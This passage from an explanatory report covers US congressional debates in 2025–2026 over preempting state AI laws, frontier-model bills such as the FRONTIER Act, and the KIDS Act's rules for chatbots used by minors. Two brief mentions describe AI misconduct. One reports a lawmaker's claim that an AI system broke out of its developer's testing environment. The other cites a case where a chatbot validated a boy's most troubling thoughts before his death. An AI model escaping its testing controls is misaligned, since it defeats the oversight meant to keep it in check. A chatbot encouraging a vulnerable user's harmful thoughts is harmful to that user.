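President Trump returned to the issue with an executive order on 11 December 2025. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so Trump put pressure on the states instead. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to identify the state AI laws it considered too burdensome and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave some in place, including those on child safety.

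The White House published its framework for that law on 20 March 2026. The same day, Guthrie, Speaker Mike Johnson, Majority Leader Steve Scalise and two other committee chairs issued a joint statement, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (House Judiciary Committee, 2026). They committed the House to acting on the framework and said Congress "must take action" if the country is to beat China.

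An article republished by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said the framework was meant to protect children and creators, address censorship and give local communities a say over data centers, while overriding most state AI rules. Democrats said it lacked rules on privacy, transparency and labor, a way for consumers to seek redress, and a serious role for the states. The article also raised the question of whether Democrats should wait for more leverage if they expected to win the House in November. In April, Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) said a federal standard had little chance of passing that year.

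### The Obernolte–Trahan bills

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan, who had argued opposite sides at the May 2025 hearing, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, joined them. All three sit on Bilirakis's subcommittee.

At the hearing where she attacked the moratorium as a "giveaway", Trahan also said that a patchwork of state laws was bad for innovation, business and consumers. A year later she agreed to override state laws in this draft, which, unlike the moratorium, offered federal rules in return. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing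 over $1 billion in property damage. A developer that broke the safety rules could owe up to $1 million a day.

The preemption was also much narrower. It covered only state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, and it would end after three years. States could keep regulating how people and companies use AI. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots would be unaffected.

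The moratorium would probably have blocked both Utah's law regulating mental health chatbots and California's law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The draft would leave Utah's law in place, because it concerns a product in use, and override California's, because it concerns development. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) confirmed that the draft would override the training-data law, along with part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated content. Her office objected that the training-data law also burdens start-ups and open-source developers.

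Safety laws in California, New York and Illinois for the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models, were more contentious. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" them, meaning similar standards would apply nationally and state attorneys general could still enforce them. But Roll Call noted that the draft doesn't distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The three states could not make these rules stricter while the preemption lasted.

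This is why some groups that want strict AI rules opposed the draft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called its preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn federal minimum standards into a limit on what states could require. ARI ran advertisements against the draft in Trahan's home state. LawAI, a legal research group, considered it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but thought Congress should not pass it as written. LawAI said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

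Trahan said she was open to changes (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says*). On 1 July, Guthrie said not to "count out" a framework that year and suggested the bipartisan proposal as a starting point (Whitford, 2026, *US Rep. Guthrie says 'don't count out' AI regulatory framework this year*).

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill drawn from the draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described requirements that increase with the developer's size, including independent audits, risk plans and reports of serious incidents. Trahan said an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

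The bill still overrides state safeguards. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI welcomed the audits and enforcement powers but objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all laws aimed at AI, for ten years | None |
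| Trump's order, December 2025 | None directly, but it threatens states with lawsuits and lost funds | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Most AI laws | Some protections, including for children and creators |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Safety plans and penalties for the largest developers |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | State safeguards for advanced models | Audits, risk plans and incident reports, depending on the developer's size |

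The SECURE Data Act, Joyce's privacy bill, could also override some state AI laws, through its clause on laws that "relate to" its provisions.

Neither Bilirakis nor Schakowsky appears to have taken a public position on the June draft or the FRONTIER Act. Schakowsky's record suggests she would dislike the preemption, but she opposed the moratorium partly because it gave consumers nothing in return, and that objection is weaker against these bills. Bilirakis's silence is more surprising, since members of his subcommittee wrote them.

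By September the larger obstacle was Republican leaders' reluctance to regulate AI at all. Trump called warnings about AI's dangers a "hoax", and Johnson said companies "can self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Both had wanted a national law to replace state ones. Most Democrats would accept such a law only with firm federal rules, which Trump was now rejecting. Jeffries, the Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of his party's efforts on AI, although some Democrats disliked her preemption clause. On 16 September Guthrie said action might wait until 2027.

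### Open models, trade rules and data centers

Bilirakis has had more success with AI bills that avoid this dispute. He held a hearing on American competitiveness in June 2026, and on 1 September his subcommittee marked up 12 bills, listed in House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026). The 12 included Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which the subcommittee approved and sent to the full committee.

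The Open-Source AI Leadership Act concerns open models, which anyone can download and run. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would find out what keeps people from using American open models and help remove those barriers. It would also assess models from China and other adversaries for censorship, security flaws and risks to Americans' data, and publish a comparison with American models. *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Congressman Gabe Evans, 2026) describes these duties and mentions no new limits on state laws.

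In July 2026, Schakowsky and Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote a letter about trade rules, another possible limit on AI regulation. Trade agreements can restrict what governments demand of technology companies. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, for instance, generally bars each country from requiring access to the source code of software owned by companies from the other two as a condition of selling it there. The agreement makes an exception for specific investigations, but such a rule could hinder routine AI audits.

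Pallone's main AI dispute with Guthrie is now about data centers. Pallone has threatened to halt their construction if he cannot get federal rules for them. Guthrie has emphasized the need for more electricity, and said at the May 2025 hearing that beating China in AI depended on energy and "the right regulatory structure".

Republicans have accepted part of the complaint about costs. In March, Guthrie and other party leaders promised action on AI and data centers (Davidson, 2026, *Trump AI directive could spur congressional action on data centers*). By mid-September, the House was preparing to vote on a bill to shield residents from data center costs (St. George, 2026, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*). No vote on AI regulation itself was expected soon.

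## What have they proposed on children's safety online and AI chatbots?

Bilirakis sponsors the House version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). Guthrie put it into a larger package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which also sets rules for AI chatbots. Committee Democrats opposed the package in March 2026, largely because it would have overridden state laws. Guthrie conceded that point in June, and the House then passed the bill. Bilirakis, Schakowsky, Pallone and Guthrie all voted for it. The bill has not become law.

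### Bilirakis's Kids Online Safety Act

The Senate passed its version of KOSA 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. The Senate bill's central provision was a duty of care, a legal obligation on platforms to take reasonable steps to keep their design from harming minors. Bilirakis's 2024 bill also included one, but only for the largest platforms.

The text he brought back in December 2025 had none, as The Verge Today's *House energy commerce kids online safety package hearing* reported. The Washington Times (2026) counted at least three rewrites by House Republicans in two years, meant to win over their own members and help the bill survive in court.

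The Congressional Record (2026) contains the version that the House eventually passed. It applies to social media platforms and protects users under 17. Platforms must have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address four harms:

- severe threats of violence
- sexual exploitation
- drugs, tobacco, alcohol and gambling
- financial harm from deceptive practices

Platforms must also let minors limit who can contact them, restrict location sharing, curb features that encourage compulsive use, and opt out of personalized recommendations. The most protective setting has to be the default. Parents can limit a teenager's screen time and spending, and can also control the privacy settings of children under 13. An independent auditor would check each platform every year.

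The Senate version would require platforms to "exercise reasonable care" in designing any feature, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). The harms it covers include eating disorders, depression and anxiety (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). The House list of harms includes none of these, and the House text states that it does not impose a duty of care.

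Suppose a 15-year-old watches a few dieting videos, and the platform's algorithm starts sending her more extreme ones. Under House KOSA, the platform would have to let her turn off personalized recommendations, which would probably be off by default. If she turned them on, the bill would not require the platform to address eating disorder content specifically. Under the Senate bill, regulators could argue that the platform had designed its algorithm carelessly.

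Bilirakis told the House that KOSA addresses eating disorders and self-harm content. It does so only indirectly, through the settings.

A reasonable argument for leaving out the duty of care is that a company that could be liable for a teenager's depression might remove a lot of lawful speech to be safe, and a court might then strike down the law. Trahan said the House bill's protections were "built to last". But Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat and pediatrician who worked on House KOSA and calls it her bill too, still wants a duty of care.

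Free speech groups object even to the weaker text. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects platforms to check everyone's age, because KOSA would hold them responsible if they *should* have known a user was a minor. KOSA states that it does not require age checks, but a cautious company may well decide it needs them.

### The hearing and markups

Bilirakis's subcommittee discussed 19 bills on children's safety at a hearing on 2 December 2025. Schakowsky said in her prepared statement that the bills were "not enough" and that she wanted a comprehensive privacy law for all Americans first. She called it "a shameless handout to corporations and billionaires" to block states from protecting children before Congress passed such a law.

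On 11 December the subcommittee marked up 18 bills. In her opening statement, Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, accused Republicans of pretending to protect children while they dismantled the FTC and considered overriding state AI laws. President Trump signed his order against those laws the same day. Like Schakowsky, Clarke wanted a federal privacy standard with extra protections for children and teenagers. She also said state laws were the only ones keeping children safe online. That was an exaggeration, since the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 already restricts the collection of data from children under 13.

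By the full-committee markup on 5 March 2026, Republicans had combined 12 of the proposals, including KOSA, into the KIDS Act. Three other children's bills were on the agenda:

- The children's privacy bill, known as COPPA 2.0, would extend the 1998 law to teenagers.
- The App Store Accountability Act would require app stores to check users' ages and get a parent's approval before a minor downloads an app.
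- Sammy's Law, named after a boy who died, would let parents connect outside safety software to a child's social media accounts.

| Bill | Subcommittee | Full committee, 5 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act (H.R. 7757) | Considered its parts separately | Approved 28–24 |
| Children's privacy bill (H.R. 6291) | Approved 14–10 | Not sent to the House |
| App Store Accountability Act (H.R. 3149) | Approved by voice vote | Approved 26–23 |
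| Sammy's Law (H.R. 2657) | Approved by voice vote | Approved 36–16 |

Congress Docket's *Full Committee Markup of Nine Bills* (2026) reports the subcommittee results, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup Recap* reports the full committee results. The KIDS Act vote followed party lines. Sammy's Law had support from both parties. At least six Democrats must have voted for it, since the committee has only 30 Republicans.

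Pallone said the bills would leave children "less safe online than they are today", according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026). He accused Republicans of giving large technology companies "a giant gift" by dropping the stronger protection for state laws in earlier versions. Clarke called the result a "partisan Frankenstein package" with vague enforcement.

Guthrie replied that Republicans had tried to make the bills bipartisan, but that "the absence of bipartisan consensus cannot be an excuse for inaction". Bilirakis said that protecting children "must always come before protecting corporate profits". In these remarks, neither man addressed the Democrats' most specific complaint, which was about state laws.

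### What the KIDS Act requires of chatbots

Of the four bills, only the KIDS Act has rules written for AI chatbots. They come from the SAFE BOTs Act, a bill by Erin Houchin, the Indiana Republican. A company that offers a chatbot to consumers would have to do the following for users under 17:

- **Disclosure:** tell the user that the chatbot is an AI system and not a person, at the start of their first conversation and whenever the user asks.
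- **Crisis help:** give details of a suicide hotline when the user brings up suicide.
- **False credentials:** stop the chatbot from claiming to be a licensed professional, such as a doctor or therapist.
- **Breaks:** have policies to ensure that the chatbot suggests a break after three hours of uninterrupted conversation.
- **Other harms:** have reasonable policies on sexual exploitation and on the promotion of gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol.

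These duties apply if the company knows, or should have known, that the user is a minor. A website is exempt if its chat function is incidental to its main purpose, so the help window on a shop's site is probably exempt.

At the March markup, Houchin cited a death like Sewell Setzer's, in which a chatbot had validated a boy's most troubling thoughts. Her bill would have required the company to give him a hotline number if he mentioned suicide, which might have helped. But the bill does little about teenagers' attachment to chatbots. A chatbot could still act as a teenager's girlfriend as long as it disclosed that it was a machine, and a boy who talked to it for two hours at a time, several times a day, would never reach the three-hour mark.

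The bill addresses emotional dependence on chatbots mostly through research. The National Institutes of Health would spend four years studying how chatbots affect minors' mental health, including loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The FTC would write guidance for parents, teachers and children.

### Which state laws would survive

The March version of the KIDS Act would have overridden state laws covering similar ground, Bernard explained in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (2026). It would also have held platforms responsible only if they knew that a user was a minor or deliberately avoided finding out. The trial lawyers' association AAJ (2026) warned that this would conflict with state laws that hold a platform accountable if it reasonably should have known. A bipartisan group of 44 state attorneys general also opposed the bill, according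 to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *House Should Reject KIDS Act That Benefits Big Tech, Not Kids* (2026).

Guthrie and Pallone announced a compromise on 22 June. The new text overrides a state law only if that law conflicts with the federal one, and lets states give minors "greater protection". It also preserves state law on contracts, product liability and torts (wrongs for which people can sue). The bill applies to chatbots as well as social media.

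The June version of the KIDS Act would not override a Texas law that requires pornography websites to verify users' ages, because the Act has a similar requirement and a website could comply with both. The Congressional Research Service gave a hypothetical example of a law that the Act would override, a state ban on letting gaming platforms limit any user's purchases. A company could not obey both laws, because the KIDS Act requires games to offer such limits for minors. It is hard to think of a real child safety law that the June version would override.

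This was a large concession from Guthrie and Bilirakis, who had voted for the state AI moratorium a year earlier. The bill they now backed let states regulate children's use of chatbots more strictly than Congress did. It departed less from the White House's position, since Trump had also asked in his December order for child safety laws to be left in place.

The change also weakens a criticism from Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, who said social media companies would use the bill as a defense in the lawsuits they face over harm to children. Pallone told the House that the preemption clause was meant to let those lawsuits continue, including ones based on a state duty of care. The bill's text supports that reading, although companies may still argue in court that they met the federal standard.

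The compromise also included two other things Pallone wanted, the "should have known" standard for most of the bill and a version of the children's privacy bill that had stalled in March. Companies could not use the personal data of anyone under 18 to target advertising at them, and could collect only the data they need to provide their service. They would need a parent's consent to collect data from children under 14, while older teenagers would decide for themselves. Data brokers that sell minors' data would have to register with the FTC.

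Republicans therefore accepted strict data minimization for minors, though the SECURE Data Act leaves it out for adults. They did not add a private right of action to the KIDS Act, so only the FTC and the states could enforce it, and parents who wanted to sue would have to rely on state law.

### The House vote and the Senate

The House passed the KIDS Act 267 to 117 on 29 June 2026, under a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, in this case 256 votes. Only 162 Republicans voted for the bill, so it needed Democratic votes to pass. Democrats voted 104 to 85 in favor, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for LEGISLATIVE DAY OF JUNE 29, 2026* (2026).

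Schakowsky did not speak in the debate. The bill no longer blocked the states, but it was not the comprehensive privacy law she had demanded in December. Clarke voted no, even though the compromise had removed the federal ceiling she had warned about.

Bonnie Watson Coleman, a New Jersey Democrat, said in *Rep. Watson Coleman Votes to Reject Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026) that she voted no because the bill failed to address the effects of social media on children's mental health and suicidal thoughts. Pallone acknowledged that some parents wanted Congress to go further, but said the bill was "a floor, not a ceiling". Guthrie called it "an important milestone, not a finish line".

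The main obstacle is now the Senate. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote the Senate's KOSA. In a joint statement on the day of the vote, they called the House bill "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" because it had no duty of care. On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved their version (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*), one of four children's safety bills it advanced that day (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). The Senate had already passed its own children's privacy bill in March.

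The two chambers have not agreed on a common text. In October, CBS News' *Fears about kids' online safety unite Democrats and Republicans* described momentum for federal action as still building. The KIDS Act appears to be the only one of the four House bills to pass the House, and none had become law by early December 2026.
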